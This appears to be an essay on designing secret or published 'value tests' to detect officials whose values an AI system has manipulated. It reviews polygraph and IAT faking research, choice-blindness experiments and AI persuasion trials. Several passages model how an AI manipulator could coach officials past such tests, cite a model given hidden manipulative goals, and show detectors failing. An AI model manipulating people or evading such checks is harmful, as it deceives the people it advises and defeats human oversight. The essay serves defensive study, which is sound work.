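A survey by Podimata (2025), *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, describes a model by Cohen and colleagues in which everyone starts with the same beliefs about which rules the examiner might be using. The examiner then releases just enough information to let qualified people pass without teaching unqualified people how to pass.

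The line shows how this is possible. Suppose the examiner has to use a cutoff of 1.5. If people know this, everyone at or above −0.5 is willing to move to it, and those between −0.5 and 0 pass without deserving to. Now suppose the examiner says only that the cutoff is either 1.5 or 2, and people think the two are equally likely. Stopping at 1.5 gives an even chance of passing, which is worth 1. Going on to 2 makes the pass certain, which adds another 1, while the extra distance takes away only 0.5. Anyone who moves at all therefore goes to 2, and only people at or above 0 are willing to go that far, so the vague announcement produces no mistakes. It stops working if people are more than 75 percent sure that the cutoff is 1.5, because they will then aim for 1.5 and some undeserving people will pass.

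An examiner of officials could do something similar by publishing a bank of 2,000 items and keeping secret which 20 will be used next. But partial release is useful in the model because it helps deserving people pass, and untampered officials don't need that help. The model also assumes everyone has the same beliefs, whereas a capable AI system would probably guess the next items better than the officials could. The case for partially releasing a value test therefore has to be that it reassures officials and lets outsiders criticise the items.

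### Random draws before and after people respond

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, compare two ways an examiner can choose rules at random. An adversary picks people one at a time, and each person can swap their features for a limited number of alternatives. In one version, the examiner announces the odds of using each rule, and the person responds to those odds before the examiner draws a rule. In the other, the examiner draws the rule and shows it to the person before they respond.

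The first version works less well, even though people know less when they act. The examiner may make many times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule would, and the multiple grows with the number of alternatives people have. When the examiner shows the rule first, the average number of extra mistakes per person shrinks towards zero as more people arrive.

The person being examined only wants to pass, so once they see the rule, the examiner can predict exactly what they will do. A separate adversary wants the examiner to fail, but has to choose the next person knowing only the odds of each rule being used. The examiner can also use a rule that passes everyone at a few random times. Nobody then has any reason to change their features, so the examiner sees the real ones.

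Value tampering breaks this assumption, because a tampered examinee serves the manipulator, knowingly or not. If the examinee saw the items in advance, the manipulator could finish preparing the examinee for them. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that an examiner facing a pure adversary does better to hide the random choice. For value tests, it seems sensible to publish how the draw works but keep its outcome secret until the sitting, as Kerckhoffs's principle would suggest. Sittings that everyone passes whatever they answer would be of little use, because an examinee with something to hide would not believe that damning answers had no consequences.

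The examiner can also replace a fixed threshold with a randomised rule. Podimata describes a result by Braverman and Garg that an examiner may need such a rule to get the best accuracy, although it may run into legal trouble. Suppose that the examiner publishes the scoring rule but replaces the threshold of five with a 10 percent chance of a flag for each telltale answer. A manipulator would no longer have a safe number of telltale answers to aim for. But the test would be much less accurate, flagging about 60 percent of tampered officials and 20 percent of untampered ones, compared with 76 percent and 4 percent before.

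Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, reach a conclusion closer to ordinary intuition about exams. They cite the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't tell which part the examiners would test. In a more recent example, US law schools gamed the published formula behind a well-known ranking. Some created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures, and others cut the number of full-time students to improve median admission scores.

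In one model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier for them. The employer needs both tasks done. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the worker concentrates on the easier one, and no choice of simple published contracts can get both kinds of worker to do both tasks. So the employer commits to tossing a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays more. Suppose the higher rate is 3 per unit and the lower rate is 1. A worker who puts ten units into a single task earns either 30 or 10, while one who puts five units into each earns 20 either way. The average is the same, so a worker who dislikes risk will tend to balance their effort.

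The employer has to pay workers more when using the coin toss, because they dislike the uncertainty that remains. Ederer and colleagues prove that published weights are better if the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to do both tasks, or if the employer doesn't much need effort to be balanced between the tasks. Hidden weights are better in other cases, such as when the worker only slightly prefers one task.

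In value tests, the risk falls on the wrong people, because untampered officials are likely to dislike risk, while a manipulator running many attempts at once may not care if some fail. But uncertainty about topics can hinder even a manipulator who doesn't mind risk, if preparation time is limited. Suppose tampering has affected an official's views on ten topics, the test covers five of them with four items each, and the manipulator has time to prepare the official on five. A manipulator who knows which five will be tested can cut the catch rate to about 4 percent, while one who has to choose at random leaves it at about 37 percent on average. If there were enough time to prepare the official on all ten, keeping the choice of topics secret would not help the examiner catch an examinee who conceals their views.

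### Tests that repeat over the years

Most of these models describe a single test, but officials would take one every few months. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies an examiner who keeps adjusting a rule as people arrive. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, much as university applicants look at last year's admission scores. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how long they remember past rules. When γ is 0.9, a rule from ten rounds earlier gets about a third as much weight as the latest one.

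Hiding the rule raises the worst-case bound on the examiner's mistakes by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9, or by the number of different starting points from which people can reach the same appearance. Shao and colleagues attribute the first factor to people's memory of earlier rules. After the examiner adopts the right rule, people keep responding to the old ones for a while and get the wrong verdicts. The second factor arises because people who can't see the rule may change their features even when they have no chance of passing, which hides their true features from the examiner. If they could see the rule, they would leave their features unchanged.

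These are worst cases for an examiner who never randomises, so ordinary results could be much better. In the model, the examiner also learns after every verdict whether it was right. That would almost never happen in a value test, because nobody learns for certain which officials manipulators have tampered with. Without this feedback, an examiner can't learn the right rule by trial and error, whether or not the rule is public, so most of the advantage the model gives to publication disappears.

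The closest model to a regularly changing value test comes from work on testing AI systems. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, considers a developer who trains an AI system to do well on an evaluator's tests. The evaluator wants the system to be good at everything that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. Drawing the tests at random and keeping them private means the developer has to train for everything that might come up, including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

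A simulation built from the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions illustrates this. It used eight underlying skills extracted from those results, and the evaluator knew about four of them. With published tests, the simulated developer's effort stayed on the skills the evaluator knew about. With private tests, a developer who knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best result for society.

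The benefit of secrecy depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the loss to society, and this limit grows with the gap between the tasks the developer expects and the tasks that matter. If everyone correctly assumes that a secret test is about shutting down AI systems, the test would therefore do little to protect an official's other views. A manipulator would leave the official's views on shutdown alone and change their views on, say, who should be allowed to copy the system.

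Each round also leaks information. If m is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number that exist, the limit on the loss grows in proportion to m / (m + N). Suppose an examiner has 2,000 items and tests 100 officials. If each official gets a different set of 20 and a manipulator collects them all, m reaches 2,000 after one sitting and the limit rises to half its maximum. If all the officials get the same 20 items at the same time, m is 20 and the limit is 1 percent of its maximum. The examiner should therefore prefer one shared set, as long as nobody who has finished can talk to someone who hasn't started.

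Using fewer items would also slow the leak, but it would make the test less accurate. A ten-item test that flagged anyone with three telltale answers would catch about 62 percent of tampered officials and flag 7 percent of untampered ones, which is worse on both counts than the 20-item test.

The better defence is to keep changing what the test covers. In the simulation, the evaluator's loss grew every round if gaps in the test's coverage were never corrected, but rose at first and then fell if they were. Faster correction also made it safe to reveal more tasks. Truong and colleagues conclude that evaluators should withhold some tasks at random and update the rest quickly. The worst combination was publishing every task and rarely updating them, which they say is how many AI benchmarks work now. They also warn that private tests are harder for outsiders to audit.

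This advice suits sincere examinees fairly well, since preparing them on every subject would leave the manipulator little to change. It suits concealing examinees less well, because broad preparation only makes them better at hiding their values, whereas a developer who trains for every possible task ends up with a better model. Updating the test would also be harder than updating an AI benchmark. Evaluators of AI systems learn what their tests miss when users complain about failures, but an official whose values have changed in a way the test misses may never give anyone cause to complain, or may do so only after an irreversible decision.

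## Experiments with people who know how they will be tested

In most of the models above, someone who knows a test can prepare for it. In experiments, whether they can depends on the kind of test. Reading about a test gives an examinee information, while rehearsal also gives them feedback. If information alone were enough to beat a value test, one leak of its design would make it useless. If examinees also needed rehearsal, the examiner could publish the design and keep secret only what a manipulator needs for practice, such as the items and the scoring rule.

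### Information and practice on the polygraph

Research on the polygraph most clearly separates the effect of knowing how a test works from the effect of practicing for it. The polygraph, which US government agencies use to screen staff, records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the most studied version, the comparison question test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about a crime with their reactions to vaguer questions about past misdeeds. The theory is that a guilty person reacts more to the questions about the crime, while an innocent person worries more about the vaguer ones.

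In *Effects of Information and Practice on Detection of Deception* (1978), Rovner, Raskin and Kircher recruited 72 men. Half of them stole a ring from a secretary's office on the researchers' instructions, and the other half only heard that a theft had happened. All then denied the theft in a polygraph test, with a $10 bonus for anyone who passed. Before the test, a third of the men waited for 40 minutes. Another third received detailed information about the test and suggestions for appearing innocent. The rest received the same information and also took two practice tests with feedback. Each third contained 12 guilty and 12 innocent men.

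| Preparation | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Accuracy, leaving out inconclusive results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 4% | 8% | 95% |
| Information | 88% | 4% | 8% | 95% |
| Information and practice | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 71% |

Information alone made no difference to these figures. The test wrongly failed one innocent man in each of the two groups that didn't practise. Among the men who practised, it made six errors, passing three guilty men and failing three innocent men. Rovner and colleagues also found that practice significantly worsened the scores of innocent men, while the scores of guilty men did not differ significantly between the groups.

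The harm to innocent men is relevant to the earlier worry that untampered officials might prepare because they fear a false alarm. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of the US National Academies, cites other evidence that innocent people who try to influence a polygraph test can look more deceptive as a result. Several agencies told the committee that they may treat an apparent attempt to influence the test as a failure. An untampered official who rehearsed for a value test could likewise look more suspicious, or be failed for appearing to have rehearsed.

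The conditions in the experiment were close to ideal for practice. *The Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception for Subjects With Prior Knowledge* (Rovner, 1986) describes practice tests that asked about the same theft as the real test, which followed almost immediately. After each practice test, the men could look at their own charts and discuss them with an experimenter. Rovner and colleagues doubted that a real suspect could arrange this, since a competent polygraph examiner would have to break a professional code to help. A manipulator preparing someone for a written value test would not need such help, because an AI system with the items and the scoring rule could mark the practice answers itself. That strengthens the case for showing the scoring rule only to trusted reviewers.

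### How much information is enough?

The men in Rovner's experiment got their information from a booklet and a recording that lasted less than 11 minutes, although they could spend the rest of the 40 minutes rereading the booklet and asking questions. Short instruction was common in this research. Charles Honts, a psychologist who ran many of the experiments on training, testified in US courts that reading about the polygraph was not enough to beat it. By his account, between a third and a half of the people his team trained could do so. George Maschke, a critic of the polygraph, objected that the claim about reading went well beyond the evidence. *A Criticism of Honts' Testimony on Countermeasures* (Maschke, 2000) pointed out that the "information only" groups in Honts's experiments had received at most 15 minutes of instruction. Anyone whose career depended on the result would study for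 longer. The trained groups had received at most 30 minutes, which Maschke took as a sign that training works quickly.

A later experiment addressed part of this objection. In *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test*, Honts and Alloway (2007) tested 40 people, 20 guilty of a mock crime and 20 innocent. Half of each group received a detailed book about the test and kept it for a week before being tested. The book had no significant effect on the test's validity. People who reported trying to influence the result were less likely to appear truthful.

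Neither experiment was large enough to rule out a useful effect of information. If information let one guilty person in five pass, a group of 12 would contain no passes about 7 percent of the time. At least five of the ten guilty readers would have had to pass for the difference in pass rates to be statistically significant by the usual standard, even if no guilty person without the book had passed. Comparing scores is more sensitive than counting passes, but ten people per group is still very few.

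The evidence that practice helps guilty people pass is also weaker than the fall from 95 to 71 percent suggests. Three of the 24 guilty men who received information in Rovner's experiment passed, and all three had also practised. If practice made no difference, chance would produce that split about 11 percent of the time. A 1994 experiment by Honts, Raskin and Kircher with 120 people provides better evidence, because training lowered the polygraph's accuracy. The National Research Council noted that most of the evidence on training came from Honts and his colleagues, and wanted other laboratories to confirm it.

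The guilty knowledge test, a different kind of polygraph test, held up well against informed examinees. It looks for signs that a person recognises details of a crime that an innocent person would not know. *The Effects of Information and Practice on the Accuracy of Physiological Detection* (Rovner, 1979) describes a 1960 experiment in which the psychologist David Lykken gave people a 15-minute lecture on how the test worked and offered $10 to anyone who beat it, but nobody did. The test fits Kerckhoffs's principle rather well, because the method can be public while the details of the crime serve as the key. If a newspaper prints those details, it spoils the test for that crime only. A value test has no obvious equivalent, because an official whose values have changed may have no secret fact to recognise.

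### What a mock crime leaves out

The men in Rovner's experiment stole a ring because a researcher told them to, and they risked losing only a $10 bonus. A tampered official could lose their post, and a manipulator might have months to prepare them. These higher stakes might raise or lower accuracy. The National Research Council considered that liars with more to lose might react more strongly and be easier to catch, but that truthful people might also be frightened enough to look like liars. It found no published research on people who were both highly motivated and extensively trained, although they are the people a security agency most needs to catch.

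A mock crime also gives every guilty person one recent and unmistakable act to lie about. In staff screening, an employee who is asked about unauthorised foreign contacts may not know which contacts count. Value tests would be vaguer still, since the official might not be hiding any act, and sincere examinees aren't hiding anything. We can therefore infer very little about the accuracy of a value test from the accuracy figures for polygraphs. The difference between brief reading and practice with feedback is more likely to carry over to value tests, at least for concealing examinees, because it concerns how people learn to control a response.

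Results also vary widely between studies. The National Research Council analysed 52 sets of laboratory data, half of them from 48 people or fewer. At thresholds that failed roughly 10 percent of truthful people, the tests caught between 43 and 100 percent of liars. The committee tried to explain this variation by factors such as study quality and funding source, with little success. A single trial of a value test with a few dozen volunteers could be just as misleading, making the test look better or worse than it is.

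### Why most alarms are false when tampering is rare

To compare studies, the National Research Council used an accuracy index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The middle half of the results from laboratory and field studies lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The percentage of correct verdicts is a different measure, because it also depends on where the examiner sets the threshold and how many examinees are lying. The committee thought that the range probably overstated accuracy in real investigations and that accuracy in staff screening was almost certainly lower. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018) reviewed the next 15 years of research and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the committee's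 main conclusions still stood.

By the same measure, the invented 20-item value test from earlier would score about 0.95, so it is a flattering example.

The National Research Council worked through what a polygraph with an index of 0.90, more than it expected in practice, would do in a workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal staff who fail | Loyal staff who pass |
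|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 |

With the sensitive threshold, only one in 200 people who fail the test is a spy. With the strict threshold, about one in 20 is, but eight of the ten spies pass. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening their employees.

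The problem is that loyal employees greatly outnumber spies. With the sensitive threshold, a spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee, but there are 999 loyal employees for every spy. Let b be the share of officials with whom manipulators have tampered, c the share of tampered officials whom the test catches and f the share of untampered officials whom it flags. The share of flags that are correct is then

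b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The 20-item test flags about 76 percent of tampered officials (c) and about 4.3 percent of untampered ones (f). If one official in a thousand is tampered, fewer than 2 percent of flags are correct. The share of correct flags rises to 15 percent if one official in a hundred is tampered, and to 66 percent if one in ten is. Half of all flags are correct when the share of tampered officials (b) is a little over 5 percent.

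Nobody knows b for value tampering, and it may not stay small. Spy agencies recruit people one by one, but an AI system that advises hundreds of officials could tamper with the values of many at once. The examiner might then learn more from a sudden rise in the number of flags than from any single flag. If manipulators tampered with 10 percent of 1,000 officials, the expected number of flags would rise from about 43 to about 115. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for such a rise, so the examiner would know that something was wrong long before knowing which officials to suspect.

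The National Research Council recommended using a failed polygraph only to start a more detailed investigation, never as a basis for action against an employee. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for those who test positive. The council's committee found no such follow-up test for people who fail a polygraph, and there is none for tampered values either.

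Repeating the same test is a poor substitute. Errors at the two sittings would not be independent, since an official who has honestly reconsidered a subject will probably give the same unusual answers both times. Even if the errors were independent, and one official in a thousand had been tampered with, acting only on officials flagged at both sittings would raise the share of flags that are correct from under 2 percent to about 24 percent, but lower the share of tampered officials caught to 58 percent.

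The committee did think polygraph screening might deter spies and prompt confessions, because people believe it works. Publishing the error rates would weaken that belief, which gives an agency a bad reason to keep them secret. Outsiders have good reason to demand publication, because the committee also warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other security measures. The same could happen with a value test whose users had never seen its error rates.

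### Questionnaires and tests with a hidden method

Psychologists also have tests that come closer to measuring values. The Implicit Association Test (IAT) times how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories, and uses differences in speed as evidence of attitudes people might not admit to. The test is meant to hide what it measures, so its resistance to faking depends partly on examinees not knowing.

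That protection doesn't last. *The Effect of Implicitly Incentivized Faking on Explicit and Implicit Measures* summarises research showing that people find it almost impossible to fake an IAT the first time they see one. They do better after several attempts, and better still if somebody gives them an effective strategy. A version of the test that checks whether a memory is true shows the same pattern. The review *The autobiographical IAT* describes an experiment in which many people guilty of a mock crime appeared innocent on their first try, but only if the researchers had taught them how.

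The right information can help people fake the IAT more than practice does, but brief information had no measurable effect on polygraph results. This is probably because people can follow instructions about a sorting task fairly easily, while bodily reactions are harder to control. If so, an examiner who scores an official's response times would probably lose much of the benefit once the scoring method leaked. New words or scenarios would not restore it, because the same strategy would still work.

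Fakers who know the method may at least be easier to spot. *Lying on the Dissection Table* compared how well computer programs could detect fakers on IATs and on ordinary questionnaires. The programs did worse on IATs when the fakers had no information about how to fake, but better on IATs when the fakers were informed. This second difference was much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when the fakers had also practised.

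Officials trying to conceal manipulated values would have a harder task than most participants in these experiments. In *Exaggeration is Harder Than Understatement, but Practice Makes Perfect!*, people took a self-esteem IAT honestly and then tried to fake a high or a low score, first using their own ideas and later using recommended strategies. If an examiner compared an official's answers with an earlier record, the official would need to hit a particular score, because overshooting could look as suspicious as falling short.

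Information about the test matters much less on ordinary questionnaires. *Lying on the Dissection Table* explains that people can choose the answers that create the impression they want, so being told a strategy adds little to what they would have worked out themselves. A value test made up of plain questions would have the same weakness, because examinees who want to hide a change in their values remember their old opinions and can give those as answers.

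Integrity tests, which employers use to predict theft and other misconduct, allow a more direct comparison. Overt tests use direct questions about honesty, while covert tests infer it from questions about personality. *The Susceptibility of Overt and Covert Integrity Tests to Coaching and Faking* describes an experiment in which some people simply took both kinds of test, some tried to look good, and others were coached for one or both tests. Coaching raised scores on the overt test well above those of people who tried to look good on their own. Neither coaching nor faking seemed to work on the covert test. Later results on coaching are less clear. In some cases it did not raise the scores of people who were already trying to look good, though it did help them avoid being caught by questions meant to detect claims of unlikely virtues.

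Studies of real job applicants have larger samples, but they measure the effect of having something to gain, not of coaching. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) combined 33 studies comparing applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher by 0.45 standard deviations on conscientiousness, 0.44 on emotional stability, 0.13 on openness and 0.11 on extraversion. A difference of 0.45 puts the average applicant above about 67 percent of non-applicants. Some of this could reflect real differences between the groups, but *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* found a similar pattern in 20 studies that tested the same people twice, with moderately more favourable answers when a job was at stake.

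As a rough illustration, suppose that tampered officials improved their results on the 20-item test by 0.45 standard deviations. They would give about five telltale answers on average instead of six, and the test would catch about 60 percent of them instead of 76 percent. This loss would come from ordinary effort to look good, without a leak or a manipulator's help. The real loss could be larger or smaller, because matching one's past answers is a different task from looking conscientious.

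A secret item on a value test will therefore help most when the examinee can't tell which answer would look normal, for example when an examinee who is hiding manipulated values had no earlier view on the subject.

### Opinions that change without the person noticing

All the experiments so far involve people who know they have something to hide. The closest research on sincere examinees, who don't know this, is about choice blindness. This is people's tendency not to notice when someone swaps what they chose for something else.

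Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a nine-point scale. Some rated broad principles and others rated current issues, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then asked them to read out three of the statements and explain their ratings. They had used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two of these statements, so the form of someone who had strongly opposed e-mail surveillance now showed strong support for it.

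Participants failed to notice more than half of the reversals, and 69 percent missed at least one of the two they were given. Fifty-three percent then argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with stronger opinions noticed more often, but participants still failed to correct 31 percent of the reversals involving ratings at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing the reversals than anyone else.

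The changes could also last. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, used a tablet to show 140 people altered versions of their own answers on subjects such as schools and the environment. The participants could correct any answer by pressing a button, but they accepted 52 percent of the alterations. The researchers then asked about the same subjects again, a few minutes later and about a week later. This is how often people's new answers fell on the opposite side of the scale from their original ones:

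| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the person accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the person corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

Opinions shifted more when the researchers had asked people to explain the altered answers rather than just confirm them. Strandberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with 232 people and got the same results. They also found that people who did better on a short reasoning test corrected more alterations, but people more involved in politics did not. An official's political experience may therefore offer less protection than one would hope.

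These participants come close to being sincere examinees, a role that earlier seemed impossible to play. The experiments had changed their opinions by deception, and they believed the new opinions were their own, but the researchers knew which ones had changed. An ethics board approved the experiments, and the researchers told the participants the truth afterwards. An examiner could use the same method to try out a value test on people whose opinions had been changed in known, mild and temporary ways.

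The results also allow a rough check on the invented 20-item test. Suppose the examiner counts an answer as telltale when it has crossed to the other side of the scale since the last sitting. A week later, 12 percent of the unaltered answers had crossed, as had about 26 percent of the altered ones, including those that people corrected. The invented rates were 10 and 30 percent. At the measured rates, and assuming that each answer varies independently, a test of 20 such opinions with the same threshold of five would catch about 62 percent of people whose opinions had all undergone this treatment and flag about 8 percent of other people.

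The comparison makes the test look better than it should in some ways, because nobody was trying to help the participants pass and the researchers asked about the same opinions they had altered. No researchers appear to have both changed people's opinions and prepared them, without their knowledge, to pass a test for the change. That experiment would be the most useful one for deciding whether a value test's items need to be secret.

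A student's view on homework assistance is also very different from an official's lasting principles. The participants in the 2018 experiments were mostly young people at a Swedish university. The researchers followed them for only a week, and the effect faded considerably in that time. The experiments measured survey answers, so the results don't show whether anyone acted differently. A person who had repeatedly defended a view in public, or built a career on it, might be much quicker to notice a false record of it.

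Choice blindness also makes it risky for an examiner to show an official their old answers and ask them to explain any differences. If a manipulator had altered the record, this would repeat the procedure that changed people's opinions in these experiments, and the manipulator could use the test itself to change the official's values. An examiner should therefore protect the old answers against alteration as well as theft, and show them to the official only after the official has answered the questions again.

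## Experiments on AI persuasion and on AI models that recognise tests

The choice blindness experiments changed people's opinions with a trick that would be hard to keep up for long. An AI manipulator would more likely work through conversation, and several large trials have measured how persuasive conversations with AI are. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much Goodhart pressure such a manipulator could put on a test it knows.

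### How far one conversation moves an opinion

The largest trials took place in Britain in 2024 and 2025 and involved researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chat for about nine minutes with an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rate the statement again. The study covered 19 models and 707 political issues. On average, the chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move them by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start.

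The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point, so a manipulator might not need to know much about an official. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of the models' checkable claims were inaccurate.

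Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters who had researched the issues in advance. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human persuader. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

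Google DeepMind looked specifically at manipulation. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran nine experiments on the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments, and the rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these conversations, the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. This is how many of the people who started out against the promoted option switched sides:

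| Subject | Read cards | Talked to a model with a hidden goal | Talked to a model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards alone changed the minds of 31 to 46 percent, so many of these opinions were probably held lightly. The results also varied a lot by subject, so it is risky to apply any of them to an official's lasting principles. Actions changed less than opinions. In the policy experiments, 40 percent of those who talked to the manipulative model were willing to sign a petition for its side, compared with 34 percent of those who read cards, and there was no clear effect on donations.

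One small experiment measured something closer to values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale and for strictness if it was below. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after arguments for leniency and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after arguments for strictness. But extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. The researchers report that further analysis ruled out this explanation, although their comparison scenarios started near the middle, where such drift would hardly show.

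Views on how severely to punish the same acts did not change consistently, so a test that covered only punishment might not have detected the change in moral judgement. This is some evidence that a manipulator can change one kind of answer without changing closely related ones.

### How quickly the changes fade

In the 2025 trials, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. In Teng's experiment the changes lasted for the full two weeks of follow-up, but that is too short to tell whether moral judgements are more durable than political opinions.

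A manipulator who relied on single conversations would have to keep repeating them to maintain both the tampering and the prepared answers. An AI system that an official uses every day could do this. It is unclear how much its influence would build up, because most persuasion studies measure only the immediate effect of one conversation. *Talk2AI* (2026) points out this limitation, and the project recorded people discussing the same topic with an AI model over four weeks.

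### What a manipulator could gain from knowing the test

The 2025 trials also tested extra training for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change opinion most. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of two openly available models, raising the smaller one from about 6 points to about 9. It added only about 0.6 points for more advanced commercial models.

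The method works only because the persuader can measure success, which is the advantage that Wei Dai described. A manipulator preparing an official for a test could use the same method to reward replies that change the official's view on one subject without changing their answers to the test items. If the items and scoring rule were public, the manipulator could pay thousands of people to talk to the AI system and then take the test, whereas with a secret test it would have to guess the items and scoring rule and train the system on those guesses.

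No study appears to have trained an AI system to help people it has persuaded pass a test for manipulated values. The 2025 trials trained AI systems only to change people's beliefs. Researchers could adapt these trials by giving the test items to one AI system, withholding them from another, and comparing how many of the people each system persuades pass the test. The difference would measure how much keeping the items secret helps the test detect manipulation.

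Until someone runs that experiment, the existing figures allow only a rough estimate for the invented 20-item test. Suppose a sincere official whose values have been changed would give telltale answers on 30 percent of items, instead of the normal 10 percent. The manipulator knows the items and holds one conversation with the official about each, to restore the old answer. Assume each conversation has a 48 percent chance of removing a telltale answer caused by tampering, which is the share of opponents that AI won over in the 2026 experiments. Assume also that this effect fades as quickly as the measured changes in opinion did.

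| Time of the preparation | Telltale answers | Tampered officials caught |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 30% | 76% |
| Just before the test | 20% | 39% |
| A month before | 26% | 63% |
| Ten months before | 29% | 72% |

The real effect could be smaller, because some of the people in that 48 percent would have changed their answer anyway. It could also be larger, because a manipulator could return to the same item several times. But even this crude preparation halves the catch rate if the manipulator knows both the items and the date. Keeping the date secret would help against this kind of preparation and requires almost nothing of the examiner.

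A very large item bank might also protect against the preparation of sincere examinees, even if every item were public. The conversations in the first 2026 experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. At that length, covering 20 known items would take less than five hours, but covering a published bank of 2,000 would take about 470 hours, or more than 15 months at an hour a day. By the end, most of the effect of the earliest conversations would have faded.

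That protection is weaker if one conversation changes answers to many related items, or if the tampering is narrow. A manipulator who had changed views on only a fifth of the items in the bank could skip the rest and finish in about 93 hours. A concealing examinee needs none of these conversations because they can answer from memory.

Having to stay hidden also makes persuasion less effective. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which people picked a sponsored product about 61 percent of the time when a chatbot promoted it, but 41 percent when the chatbot was also instructed to conceal its intent. The figure was 22 percent with ordinary search results, so concealment removed about half of the chatbot's influence. A manipulator who has to avoid alarming an official's colleagues may lose a similar share. Warning officials might reduce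 a manipulator's influence less, because labelling the sponsored products and telling shoppers about the promotion lowered the rate only to 55.5 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Why scanning conversations is not enough

An examiner could try scanning people's conversations with AI systems for signs of manipulation instead of testing the people themselves. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) checked whether tools that flag manipulative text can be used to estimate how far a person's beliefs have moved. They had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, such as encouraging the person to spend money or to depend on AI for emotional support. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

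The researchers then compared nine scores from existing detection methods with the size of each person's belief change. Eight of the nine correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The highest correlation was 0.137, for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was. That rating accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in belief change.

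These tools were built to find manipulative tactics, so the result doesn't mean they fail at their own task. A single self-rating is also a noisy measure of belief, which makes any prediction look worse. AI models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's new rating directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the models were also given the person's original rating, which may explain some of their success. According to the paper's abstract, the models underestimate how much people change, but the detailed results are mixed. The average change was 3.3 points. Without personal details about the participants, GPT-4o predicted 2.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1.

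Similarly, in policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative tactics in about 30 percent of its replies when told to and 9 percent when it only had a hidden goal, yet the two versions were about equally effective. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change.

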